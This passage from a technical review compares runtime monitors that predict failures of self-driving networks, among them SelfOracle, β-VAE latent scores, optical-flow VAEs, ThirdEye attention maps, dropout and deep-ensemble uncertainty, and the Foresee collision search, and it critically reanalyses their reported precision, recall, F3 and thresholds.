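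Cai and colleagues trained the network on 15,920 images with light rain or none and the vehicle up to 50 metres away. They then tested it with heavier rain, with a vehicle twice the normal size, and at distances between 15 and 45 metres, which they had left out of the training images for that test. The ranges in the table cover settings with 5, 10 and 20 draws per image.

| Test drives | Error counted | Plain pixel error | Weighted error |
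|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | False alarms | 0 of 50 | 3–4 of 50 |
| Heavy rain | Misses | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Double-size vehicle | Misses | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Missing distances | Misses | 11–14 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |

The weighting increased false alarms, although it was meant to make the monitor more robust. Cai and colleagues noticed that the weighted p-values fell towards the end of an ordinary drive. By that point the vehicle ahead fills more of the image, so more pixels are relevant and more errors count towards the score. Their formula divides by the number of pixels. Dividing by the total relevance instead might remove the effect, but they did not try it.

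With 50 drives, a rise from none to three or four could be chance. The fall in misses is too large to be chance, but the weighted monitor may just raise more alarms of every kind. Both scores used the same alarm settings, and Cai and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the network trained without the middle distances. A lower threshold might have cut the plain monitor's misses too. A fair test would set each monitor's threshold so that both give the same number of false alarms.

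There is little evidence on delay. The weighted monitor raised its alarm earlier in one plotted drive with the double-size vehicle, but Cai and colleagues report no averages. They also did not separately examine the case of an unfamiliar but harmless object beside the road. They say that using the distance estimate brought no significant improvement over methods that use only the image.

Relevance weighting also has a risk, because the relevance comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check. If that network never learned to react to pedestrians, it may assign a pedestrian almost no relevance, and a badly reconstructed pedestrian would then barely raise the anomaly score.

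All these tests measure shift detection. At the start of the drive with the double-size vehicle, for instance, the network greatly underestimated the distance to it. That error would make the car brake too early rather than crash, but the alarm still counts as correct.

### Scoring the code instead of the image

Another option is to compute the anomaly score without the rebuilt image. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a β-VAE, which multiplies the Kullback–Leibler penalty on the code by a number β. A β somewhat above 1 tends to concentrate information about the scene in a few of the code's numbers. Ideally, one number would respond to rain and another to brightness.

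Ramakrishna and colleagues chose β and the length of the code using the "mutual information gap", which measures how much more information the code's most informative number carries about a feature, such as rain, than the second most informative number does. The gap runs from 0 to 1. Their best network, with 30 numbers and a β of 1.4, had a gap of 0.0018, so by this measure it hardly separated the features.

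They then looked for the numbers that changed most with rain and brightness. For every frame, they calculated how far each number's distribution lay from the reference, then averaged how much this divergence changed from one frame to the next. They did this for three training scenes with different amounts of rain and three with different brightness. The detector used the five of the 30 numbers whose averages differed most between scenes.

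The anomaly score is the average divergence of those five numbers. Including the other 25 would dilute a change. Suppose every number normally has a divergence of 0.1 and unfamiliar rain raises one of the five to 2. The average over five numbers goes from 0.1 to 0.48, but the average over all 30 reaches 0.16. The monitor feeds the score into a martingale and cumulative sum like those of Cai and Koutsoukos, using the last 20 frames.

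Ramakrishna and colleagues compared five numbers with the full code for three other choices of β and code length. Selection raised the F1 score each time, from 86% to 96%, from 69% to 85% and from 90% to 95%. They also report the monitor's sensitivity to whichever of rain and brightness it detected less well. This rose in two of the networks but fell from 73% to 63% in the other. The final monitor reached an F1 score of 97% and a sensitivity of 96%. (They print the formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round. This doesn't affect F1, but the sensitivity figures may be precision.)

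A monitor that flagged every frame would have had an F1 score of about 75%, which is the baseline for the F1 scores here, because most of the test frames were unfamiliar. The frames came from an ordinary drive, a drive with sudden rain and glare, and a drive on a new road.

### The β-VAE against reconstruction loss

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the comparison in CARLA with a DAVE-2 network steering. Each test scene lasted 20 seconds. After two seconds, the rain setting rose from 40 to 60, the brightness setting rose from 25 to 60, or both rose together. Neither setting exceeded 50 in the training images. Another scene used a road absent from the training images. The baseline monitors used VAE reconstruction loss, with either one VAE for rain or brightness alone or a pair covering both. Each VAE had a 1,024-dimensional latent space.

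| | β-VAE, five numbers | Reconstruction, one network | Reconstruction, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection delay | 12.6 frames | 13 frames | 12.9 frames |
| Processing time per image | 74 ms | 53 ms | 57 ms |
| Memory | 2.5 GB | 3.6 GB | 7.2 GB |

At 13 frames a second, all three took about one second to raise the alarm. The β-VAE raised it less than half a frame sooner, which makes no practical difference. It used less memory because it needs no decoder, but it took longer to process each frame, at 74 milliseconds, which barely fits into the 77 milliseconds between frames.

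In the scenes where only rain or only brightness changed, the reconstruction network for the other feature had precision and recall close to zero. The two networks together did much better. Covering many features this way would require a network for each, and the β-VAE's main practical advantage is that it avoids this need.

The largest difference came on the new road, where Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for the β-VAE and about 1% for the reconstruction monitors. These figures measure how well the monitors identified the cause. The reconstruction monitors correctly detected that the images were unfamiliar, but their alarm counted as false because neither rain nor brightness had changed. The β-VAE has separate alarms for these two features, and neither went off.

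*Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, by Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, describes an earlier version that used nine of the 30 numbers. It had a precision of 97% and a recall of 86% over four CARLA experiments, but was not compared with a reconstruction monitor.

The test car moved at half a metre a second, so it covered about half a metre during the delay. At 30 miles an hour it would have covered 13 metres. An alarm also handed the steering to CARLA's autopilot, which uses the simulator's own data instead of the camera, so rain could not mislead it. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe one drive in which heavy rain sent the car into a side wall, but they do not count how many test drives would have ended in a crash without the monitor.

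### Movement between frames

A monitor that examines one image at a time can easily miss a car that suddenly swerves into the lane, because the car may look normal in every frame and only its movement is unusual. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, therefore trained a VAE on optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the image has moved since the previous frame.

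Feng and colleagues' monitor computes six flow maps from seven consecutive frames. One encoder receives the horizontal movement and another the vertical, and each produces a code of 12 numbers. The score is the total divergence of both codes from their reference. This design changes both the input and the score, so either could explain a better result than reconstruction loss. Feng and colleagues also built a single-frame β-VAE monitor, which helps separate the two effects.

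Their training data were 27,519 images from Synthia, a collection of simulated driving videos, and 1,870 from nuScenes, a collection of real city driving recordings. They did not use CARLA. The table gives each monitor's precision at the threshold where it detects 95% of the unusual examples.

| Change | Reconstruction loss | β-VAE code | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual movement, Synthia | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
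| Simulated rain, Synthia | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Rain added to Synthia videos | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Rain added to nuScenes videos | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The motion monitor had the highest precision in every row, and the β-VAE never clearly beat reconstruction loss, so most of the improvement probably came from using movement as the input. On real video, the motion monitor's lead in precision was small, and reconstruction loss did slightly better across all thresholds, with an AUC-ROC of 0.87 compared with 0.83 for the motion monitor.

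The advantage was also small for unusual movement, which the monitor was designed to detect, and more than half of its alarms were false. Feng and colleagues then replaced the standard reference distribution with a much narrower one based on the movement in the training videos, and changed how they measured the distance from it. Precision on unusual movement rose to 0.83.

The unusual clips included a pedestrian or car appearing in the lane, a crash ahead and a sudden drop in the distance to the next vehicle. They also included the car's own turns at junctions, because the Synthia training videos showed only straight driving, so an alarm at a normal turn counted as correct. No driving network controlled the car in the videos, so there were no driving failures to predict.

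Feng and colleagues also trained each monitor on one collection and tested it on the other. In six of eight such tests, the single-frame monitors had an AUC-ROC of about 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. The motion monitor's AUC-ROC fell by at most 0.064. Unfamiliar streets in another collection may raise a single-frame monitor's anomaly score so much that rain adds little, whereas movement differs less from one city to the next.

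### Fog, snow and darkness

Because the monitor ignores the appearance of the road, it may not detect fog, although it can still follow movement in it. In the examples that Feng and colleagues show, fog barely changes the optical flow. To detect poor visibility, they went back to reconstruction loss, with a correction.

The correction is needed because an autoencoder can easily rebuild a picture with little detail, even if it has never seen anything like it. Fog and darkness remove detail, which can cancel out the rise in error that unfamiliarity should cause. Feng and colleagues therefore scale up the error when an image has less entropy, a measure of its complexity, than the average training image. Their printed formula takes the minimum of two values where this description requires the maximum. At a 95% detection rate, the correction raised precision from 0.54 to 0.71 for darkness in Synthia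 and from 0.63 to 0.79 for fog in nuScenes. It did not improve precision for fog in Synthia, perhaps because those images were very bright.

Kaur and colleagues compared the uncorrected loss with the β-VAE and motion scores in CARLA, using them as baselines for their own monitor. The table gives the AUC-ROC values.

| Condition | Reconstruction loss | β-VAE code | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
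| Snow | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Reconstruction loss performed close to guessing in all three conditions. A threshold that detected 90% of the unfamiliar examples also flagged about 98% or more of the ordinary ones. Lack of detail could explain this for fog and night, but it is a less obvious explanation for snow. The β-VAE was excellent in snow but worse than guessing in fog, so a monitor tuned to rain and brightness can't be relied on in other weather.

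The same pixel error had detected all 92 rainy drives in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking experiment. Those drives all repeated the manoeuvre used for the training images, which may have made the rain easier to detect. Kaur and colleagues had an interest in showing that older monitors do badly, but a result this close to chance is hard to explain by tuning alone. It suggests that plain reconstruction loss can fail to detect even a change in the weather, let alone predict whether that change will make the car crash.

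## Comparison with monitors that look inside the driving network

A badly trained driving network can fail on an ordinary sunny road. An autoencoder may still reconstruct the camera images from that road well, so the reconstruction loss stays low and no alarm goes off. The two networks share training images, but the loss contains no information about the driving network's internal state.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to SelfOracle in *ThirdEye*, although two of them, Stocco and Tonella, had helped to build SelfOracle. In one of their examples, a badly trained network misses a right-hand bend on a sunny track and drives straight off the road. SelfOracle's loss passes the threshold only after the car has left the road. The score from their own monitor, also called ThirdEye, peaks a few seconds earlier.

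### Scoring the driving network's attention

ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. If $f(x)$ is the angle for image $x$, the map is the derivative

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

A pixel on the edge of the road might have a large value, while a pixel of cloud might have a value near zero. The derivative can differ sharply between two almost identical images, so ThirdEye adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the 20 maps. In ordinary driving, most of the attention falls on the sides of the lane, but some of it moves to the background shortly before a failure.

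*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had already reported that a second network could predict steering errors better from saliency maps than from camera images. That network had to be trained on examples of errors, whereas ThirdEye needs only data from normal driving.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues tried three ways of reducing a map to one number:

- the average attention over all pixels;
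- the average change in attention since the previous map;
- the reconstruction loss of a VAE trained on nominal attention maps.

The VAE version applies SelfOracle's method to attention maps instead of camera images. Both autoencoders use a two-dimensional latent code and train on squared error, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the input.

The meaning of the other two scores is less clear. The published formula for the change score averages the signed differences, so if attention moves from the road to the sky and the total stays the same, the gains and losses cancel and the score is zero. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues also expect attention to weaken before a failure, which should lower the average score, yet their alarm goes off when that score is high.

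ThirdEye takes either the highest or the mean score in each window of about a second. It sets its threshold as SelfOracle does, by fitting a Gamma distribution to nominal scores and choosing the value that 5% of nominal windows should exceed.

### Planting faults in a driving network

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues produced failures on familiar images by using DAVE-2 networks from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates developers' mistakes, such as mislabelled training data or a poor learning rate. They tested these networks on sunny Udacity tracks, discarded those that failed constantly and kept 20 one-lap drives.

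The comparison also used 51 drives in bad weather by a DAVE-2 network with no planted faults. Twenty-one came from the original SelfOracle recordings, which include large changes in light. The other 30 had milder conditions, with rain, fog or snow at ten strengths and no darkening of the sky. The three sets contain 349 failures, about two thirds of them from planted faults.

The table gives precision and recall in per cent, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before each failure. All the monitors use the highest score in each window.

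| Precision / recall | Average attention | Change in attention | Rebuilt attention maps | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 39 / 90 | 30 / 100 | 27 / 89 | 23 / 87 |
| Moderate weather | 44 / 78 | 34 / 96 | 34 / 98 | 23 / 98 |
| Planted faults | 82 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 48 / 74 |

SelfOracle did worst on planted faults, which is consistent with the objection. In bad weather, it detected about as many failures as the version of ThirdEye that rebuilds attention maps. With planted faults, that version detected every failure and SelfOracle detected 74%. Since the two differ mainly in what they rebuild, SelfOracle's reliance on the camera image seems to be a bigger weakness than its use of reconstruction loss.

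SelfOracle still reacted to most planted faults, but late. Its recall was 97% one second before the failure, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three. The loss probably rises shortly before the failure because a car drifting off the road sees it from an unusual camera angle. When the mean score in each window was used instead of the highest, recall fell to 59%, 9% and 3%.

### How much of ThirdEye's lead is real

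Stocco, Nunes and colleagues rank the monitors by the F3 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

A monitor with a precision of 42% and a recall of 100% has an F3 of 88%, but if the two figures are swapped, its F3 is 45%. The measure suits a setting where a missed crash is far worse than a false alarm, but it penalises false alarms only lightly. A monitor that detects every failure scores 71% even if four in five of its alarms are false.

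ThirdEye's best versions have an average F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle, which Stocco, Nunes and colleagues describe as a 49% improvement. However, they report an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle in extreme weather, and its reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give about 68%. Averaging over different kinds of weather could explain the gap only if precision was close to zero in most of them. If 68% is used instead, SelfOracle's average would be 69% and ThirdEye's improvement would be 23%.

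ThirdEye's perfect recall on planted faults may also overstate how well it predicts failures. Its alarm threshold came from a sound network's sunny drives, but the attention maps compared with that threshold came from the faulty networks. If a planted fault made a network react twice as strongly to every pixel, average attention would double from the first frame, and the alarm might stay on for the whole lap. That would count as predicting every failure. The unnecessary alarms would not count as false positives, because Stocco, Nunes and colleagues say they measured those in nominal drives, which the sound network drove.

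The example plotted in the ThirdEye paper has distinct peaks before the failure, so a permanent alarm can't be the whole explanation. But ThirdEye's recall on planted faults hardly changed between one and three seconds, which the paper attributes to the faulty networks being uncertain all the time. In practice, engineers wouldn't know about the fault and would set the threshold using the faulty network. Repeating the test with the threshold set that way would show whether ThirdEye predicts failures or mainly recognises a different network.

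### Uncertainty as disagreement about steering

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) measures the driving network's uncertainty instead of an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. The score is the variance of several steering angles predicted for the same image.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Stocco and Tonella had used to recognise false alarms, gets these angles from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units on each pass. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. In a made-up example with five passes, the angles in degrees might be:

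| | Steering angles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny bend | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| Same bend in snow | 4, −3, 9, 1, −6 | 1.0 | 27.6 |

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks with the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Training pushes all the networks towards the human driver's steering angle on familiar images, so they nearly agree there, but nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar images.

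Both methods measure disagreement between predictions, so they can miss errors that the predictions share. For example, if every network in an ensemble were trained on the same wrong labels, they might all predict the same wrong steering angle, and the variance would stay low.

Grewal and colleagues tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. The best dropout setting switched off 5% of the units and used 32 passes, and more passes did not help. Networks with more than 40% of their units switched off could not complete a lap.

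### The 2024 results

Grewal and colleagues reused the three sets of drives from the ThirdEye study, more than 70 simulations in all. They count 265 failures instead of the original 349 and don't explain the difference. Each cell gives precision, recall and F3 in per cent, averaged over one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Precision / recall / F3 | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Planted faults | Average |
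|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 / 92 | 44 / 84 / 76 | 65 / 57 / 57 | 60 / 79 / 75 |
| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 / 66 | 12 / 75 / 47 | 43 / 95 / 84 | 24 / 88 / 66 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 / 71 | 26 / 83 / 67 | 63 / 95 / 90 | 37 / 92 / 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 91 / 89 / 89 | 100 / 92 / 93 | 78 / 94 / 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 / 87 | 96 / 92 / 93 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 79 / 96 / 92 |
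| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 / 90 | 98 / 93 / 93 | 96 / 94 / 94 |

As predicted, SelfOracle again did worse on planted faults than in bad weather. Its recall was 95% in extreme weather and 84% in moderate weather, but 57% on planted faults, where every other monitor reached at least 92%.

In extreme weather, SelfOracle had a higher F3 than ThirdEye, dropout and the two smaller ensembles. Overall, the ensembles led SelfOracle by a statistically significant margin, while dropout's one-point lead was not significant.

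The next table gives recall by the time left before the failure.

| | All sets: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Planted faults: 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 100% | 97% | 87% |
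| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

These windows are scored separately, and SelfOracle's 57% on planted faults is an average across them. The share of failures with an alarm in any window must be at least 82%, its recall in the final second. But at 30 miles an hour a car covers 40 metres in three seconds and only 13 metres in one, so the later alarms leave much less room to respond.

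The results only go up to three seconds, which Grewal and colleagues consider enough to avoid a failure at that speed, so the results do not show whether an ensemble would give a human driver the four seconds or more that the original SelfOracle study allowed.

### False alarms

Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that deep ensembles detected most misbehaviours without false alarms. The ensemble of 50 networks came close to this, but with five or ten networks, 58% of the alarms in extreme weather were false.

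The papers don't report false alarms per hour, but each threshold implies a target rate. If windows last one second and the threshold is set so that one in 1,000 exceeds it in ordinary driving, the monitor should raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the threshold is set for one in 20, it should raise 180.

| | False alarms an hour allowed by the threshold | Processing time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
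| SelfOracle | 36 | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| ThirdEye | 180 | About 105 times that of an ensemble | 7.3 GB |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 36 | 13.6 ms | 0.6 GB |
| Ensemble of 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 ms | Not reported |
| Ensemble of 50 | 3.6 | 17.7 ms | 1.4 GB |

The ensembles thus detected more failures than SelfOracle even with a stricter threshold, which strengthens the case for them. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for every monitor and reported each monitor's results at its best one. Engineers couldn't choose a threshold that way without recorded failures. Grewal and colleagues also tried 465 combinations of setting and threshold for the two uncertainty methods, compared with five each for SelfOracle and ThirdEye. That gave the uncertainty methods more chances of a lucky result, although the ensembles did well at every threshold.

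It is also unclear which false alarms the precision figures include. Grewal and colleagues say they counted false positives in sunny drives, but also that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. If the false positives all come from sunny drives, the figures leave out alarms raised in rain while the car was driving safely, which were SelfOracle's most common error in 2020.

False-alarm rates would be based on very little driving. Each of the three sets has one sunny drive, which was also used to set the threshold. Two laps contain 11,031 images, so three laps last less than half an hour at the original study's frame rate. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms in half an hour could average up to six an hour over a longer period.

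### Running cost

The processing times were measured on a desktop processor, without using a graphics card. An ensemble of five was about five times as fast as SelfOracle. If ThirdEye's figure refers to that ensemble, it needs roughly 260 milliseconds per image. That is about four images a second, too slow for a camera that takes ten or more. Dropout runs one network 32 times, so it took about as long as SelfOracle.

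The autoencoder probably accounts for little of SelfOracle's 27.6 GB of memory use. At the usual four bytes per weight, an autoencoder of that size would have about seven billion weights, while each DAVE-2 network takes up 4.7 MB. The test program may have loaded all the images at once.

### Why the scores changed between studies

ThirdEye beat SelfOracle in all three sets in 2022, but only on planted faults in 2024.

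| F3 score | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | ThirdEye, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 33% (68% from the formula) | 80% | 92% | 66% |
| Moderate weather | 69% | 80% | 76% | 47% |
| Planted faults | 69% | 96% | 57% | 84% |

Both studies used the version of ThirdEye that scores changes in attention, with the same 5% threshold. SelfOracle's threshold changed from 5% to 1%, which should raise its precision and lower its recall. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changes in both monitors' scores to window length. The earlier study had treated 15 frames as one second, although different computers had recorded the drives at different frame rates. The number of failures also fell from 349 to 265, which may have affected the scores.

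If such details can reverse the ranking in bad weather, neither study's ranking for those conditions is reliable. ThirdEye's lead on planted faults is the only result that appeared in both studies, and the problem with its threshold may affect both.

SelfOracle's figures differ from those of 2020 for several further reasons:

- The 2020 study ignored alarms in the last 50 frames before a failure. The later studies count alarms within about three seconds of it, so they mostly score a part of the drive that the original left out.
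- The 2020 study counted false positives in safe stretches of bad weather. The later ones appear to count them in sunny drives.
- SelfOracle originally averaged the loss over recent frames. The later studies' main results use the highest loss in each window, which in 2022 raised its recall on planted faults from 24% to 74%.
- The 2020 results combine three driving networks, while the later studies use only DAVE-2 and add milder weather and planted faults.

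The rise in precision from 28% in 2020 to 60% in 2024 therefore doesn't mean that SelfOracle improved.

### Whether the ensemble looked inside the network

Grewal and colleagues describe their uncertainty methods as white-box, meaning that the methods use the driving network's internals. But the ensembles don't seem to have had access to the networks that caused the failures. The researchers trained new DAVE-2 networks, kept only those that could drive several sunny laps without a mistake, and used them to score the existing recordings. In the drives with planted faults, a faulty network had steered the car, and a group of sound networks later gave differing outputs for the recorded images.

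The ensemble detected 92% to 95% of the planted-fault failures, compared with SelfOracle's 57%. An autoencoder misses many failures on familiar roads, but if both monitors had only the recorded images to work with, a monitor can detect most such failures without looking inside the faulty network. Disagreement about steering may be a better signal than pixel error because it depends on what the image implies for driving.

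The experiment also leaves out the harder case, in which every network in the ensemble has the same fault. This would happen if a developer didn't know that some labels were wrong and trained every network on them. An experimenter would have to test this case to find out whether an ensemble can detect its own faults. The sound networks also allow a simpler check, comparing their average steering angle with the faulty network's. A large difference would reveal the fault directly, even if the sound networks agreed with each other.

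### The case for a separate autoencoder

In 2020, Stocco and colleagues said SelfOracle's main advantage was that it doesn't require access to the driving network or changes to it. They also argued that simple internal measures of confidence are unreliable for networks as complex as those that drive cars.

The other methods need more access to the driving network. To use Monte Carlo dropout, Grewal and colleagues added a dropout layer between all the layers of DAVE-2 and retrained it, so they were no longer monitoring the original network. A car maker that buys a finished driving network from a supplier may be unable to do this, and might have to repeat its safety tests if it did. ThirdEye needs no retraining but has to calculate derivatives through the network.

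SelfOracle's autoencoder doesn't require access to the driving network, but this is less of an advantage over ensembles. If an ensemble can consist of separate networks, as it seems to have done in the 2024 study, it doesn't require that access either. Training the ensemble does require the human driver's steering angles as well as the images, while the autoencoder needs only the images. SelfOracle still depends partly on the developer, because it has to be trained on images from the same conditions as the driving network.

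### Evidence from other groups

Stocco and Tonella worked on the SelfOracle, ThirdEye and uncertainty studies, so they know how to run SelfOracle properly, but each study introduced a new method and found it better than the old one. All three used the Udacity simulator, and the two later ones used the same recordings and driving network design. No other group seems to have directly replicated the studies so far.

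The closest comparison is in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025). Its method uses an image generator to alter each frame, for example by adding snow, and checks whether the steering angle stays nearly the same. On SelfOracle's crash recordings, the best version predicted 141 of 196 failures, compared with 107 for SelfOracle's VAE. The paper reports a precision of 66%, compared with 37% for the VAE.

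We can learn little about SelfOracle from this comparison. The 196 failures match the number for DAVE-2 in the original study, so the SelfOracle figures may come from that study rather than a new run. The difference in precision depends on the number of safe windows, and Zhang and colleagues scored their own method on 480 of them and SelfOracle on 3,142. Their method raised a false alarm in 15% of its safe windows, compared with 6% for SelfOracle. At 15%, their method would have raised about 471 false alarms in 3,142 windows, and its precision would have been 23%. They also say that the image generator is still too slow to use on the road.

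Uncertainty seems less useful as a monitor with a newer driving system. In *Centaur* (2025), the best of several uncertainty measures identified 62.8% of the frames on which a planning network would fail. Switching to a cautious fallback path when uncertainty was high lowered the overall driving score, and the score fell further as the monitor caught more failures.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested more directly whether looking inside the driving network helps. They used VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, with recordings of real city driving. They trained small networks to predict failure, which they defined in six ways. The table gives the results for two of these definitions. VAD failed under the first if its planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's, and under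 the second if its path touched the edge of the road where the human's did not.

| AUC-ROC | Internal features | Car's motion, command and planned path | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m off | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path touches road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features predicted failures well on their own, but adding them to the visible information did not measurably improve the predictions. Advani and colleagues also scored how unfamiliar VAD's internal image features were, which is similar in purpose to reconstruction loss. These scores predicted large path errors and collisions barely better than guessing, with an AUC-ROC of 0.50 to 0.53. For a different network, which draws maps of the lanes, the best score of this kind had an AUC-ROC of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for a monitor that used only the finished map.

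Their monitors learned from labelled failures, which SelfOracle does not have, and the planned paths never controlled a car. They also did not test an autoencoder. Still, their results fit the reading of the 2024 study in which the ensemble did well without access to the faulty network. Whether a score reflects where the car is about to go may matter more for predicting failures than whether it comes from inside the driving network.

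## SelfOracle in CARLA traffic: the Foresee study

On the Udacity tracks, SelfOracle's car drove alone, so it could only leave the road or hit something fixed. In city traffic, a car can also crash because another vehicle or a pedestrian moves into its path. Naziri, Stocco and colleagues ran SelfOracle's autoencoder on CARLA drives with other road users in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). They used it to choose which moments of a drive to retest, not to warn of a crash. Their own tool for this, Foresee, found more collisions than SelfOracle did, but they had trained SelfOracle on only 151 images, or about seven and a half seconds of driving.

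### Danger from familiar-looking vehicles

Naziri and colleagues compared the methods in Town10, one of CARLA's default maps. The danger came from how other road users moved. The weather was sunny, so rain and fog could not help the autoencoder predict misbehaviour as they had in the original SelfOracle study.

Suppose a test car will reach a junction in two seconds, and another car on the side road is 20 metres from the same point. At 10 metres a second, the other car arrives at the same time as the test car, but at 5 metres a second it arrives two seconds later. A single camera frame looks nearly the same in both cases, so the reconstruction loss is nearly the same too. Naziri and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which a slow vehicle narrowly misses the test car but a faster model in its place hits it.

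### How Foresee searches for collisions

Foresee tests driving systems before they go on the road. It starts with a simulated drive that ended without a collision, finds the near misses in it, and reruns those few seconds with small changes. This saves computing time because most of a long drive contains nothing dangerous.

To find near misses, Foresee uses the recorded positions, speeds and headings of the test car and everyone around it. It keeps vehicles that came within 10 metres and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, and checks whether their paths crossed the test car's path. If a path didn't cross, Foresee calculates where the test car might have gone with small errors in its speed and steering. From one frame to the next, the heading $\psi$ and position $(x, y)$ become

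$$\psi' = \psi + \omega\,\Delta t + \varepsilon_\psi, \qquad x' = x + (v + \varepsilon_v)\,\Delta t \cos\psi', \qquad y' = y + (v + \varepsilon_v)\,\Delta t \sin\psi'$$

where $\omega$ is the recorded turning rate, $v$ is the recorded speed, $\Delta t$ is the time between frames, and $\varepsilon_\psi$ and $\varepsilon_v$ are small random errors. At 10 metres a second, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the car 0.7 metres sideways within two seconds. If any of the altered paths passes within 2 metres of the other road user, Foresee treats the encounter as critical.

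It then ranks the encounters by risk. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Naziri and colleagues (2024) list six levels, from pedestrians who crossed close to the car (highest) to vehicles that neither crossed the car's path nor came critically close (lowest). The moment of closest approach in each encounter is called a "risky point".

Foresee extracts a 6- or 10-second clip centred on each risky point. It makes four variants of each clip by swapping a nearby vehicle for another model or giving the nearest one a random steering angle. That angle can be anything the simulator accepts, including full lock, although Naziri and colleagues call these changes conservative. Some of the collisions may therefore involve a neighbouring car that swerved too suddenly for any driver to avoid.

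The ranking component analyses a finished recording, in which the time of each road user's closest approach is already known. It couldn't run in this form in a moving car, although Naziri and colleagues call it a forecaster.

### How they built the SelfOracle baseline

To compare Foresee with SelfOracle, Naziri and colleagues replaced Foresee's forecaster with SelfOracle's VAE and kept the rest of the system. The VAE had a two-dimensional latent space, as in the original SelfOracle study, and they trained it for ten epochs.

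Naziri and colleagues deliberately trained SelfOracle on only 151 images, according to a footnote in the 2024 preprint. They feared that an autoencoder trained on too many images would learn to reconstruct risky scenes as well. The 2025 paper also mentions a training set of 125,000 images, which the developers of one of the driving systems had used for Town10.

Naziri and colleagues recorded the 151 images at 20 frames a second. During the test drives, the VAE calculated a reconstruction loss for every frame from the front camera. They averaged the losses between each pair of consecutive waypoints, the points that mark out a route, and labelled the stretches with the highest averages as risky points.

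### Collisions found by each method

The study used two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, which ranked near the top of CARLA's public leaderboard. Both combine camera images with distances measured by a laser scanner. Naziri and colleagues drove each system along 120 routes covering five kinds of traffic situation. They discarded the routes on which the car crashed, 17 for InterFuser and 9 for Transfuser, which left 103 and 111.

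The lower baseline uses waypoints chosen at random. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and up to four risky points per route. The percentages are shares of the short test drives.

| Driving system | Short test drives | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 1,116 | 32.7 (2.9%) | 65.0 (5.8%) | 93.7 (8.4%) |
| Transfuser | 695 | 20.7 (3.0%) | 23.3 (3.4%) | 28.3 (4.1%) |
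| Both | 1,811 | 53.3 (2.9%) | 88.3 (4.9%) | 122.0 (6.7%) |

Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle, and SelfOracle found 66% more than random choice. Nearly all of SelfOracle's advantage over random choice came from InterFuser.

Naziri and colleagues also tried an exhaustive search with InterFuser, testing a clip around every second of every route. With 10-second clips, it produced 233 collisions. Foresee's total was 40% of that, SelfOracle's 28% and random choice's 14%. Because the clips overlap, a single near miss can cause collisions in several of them, so these percentages don't measure the share of distinct dangers each method found.

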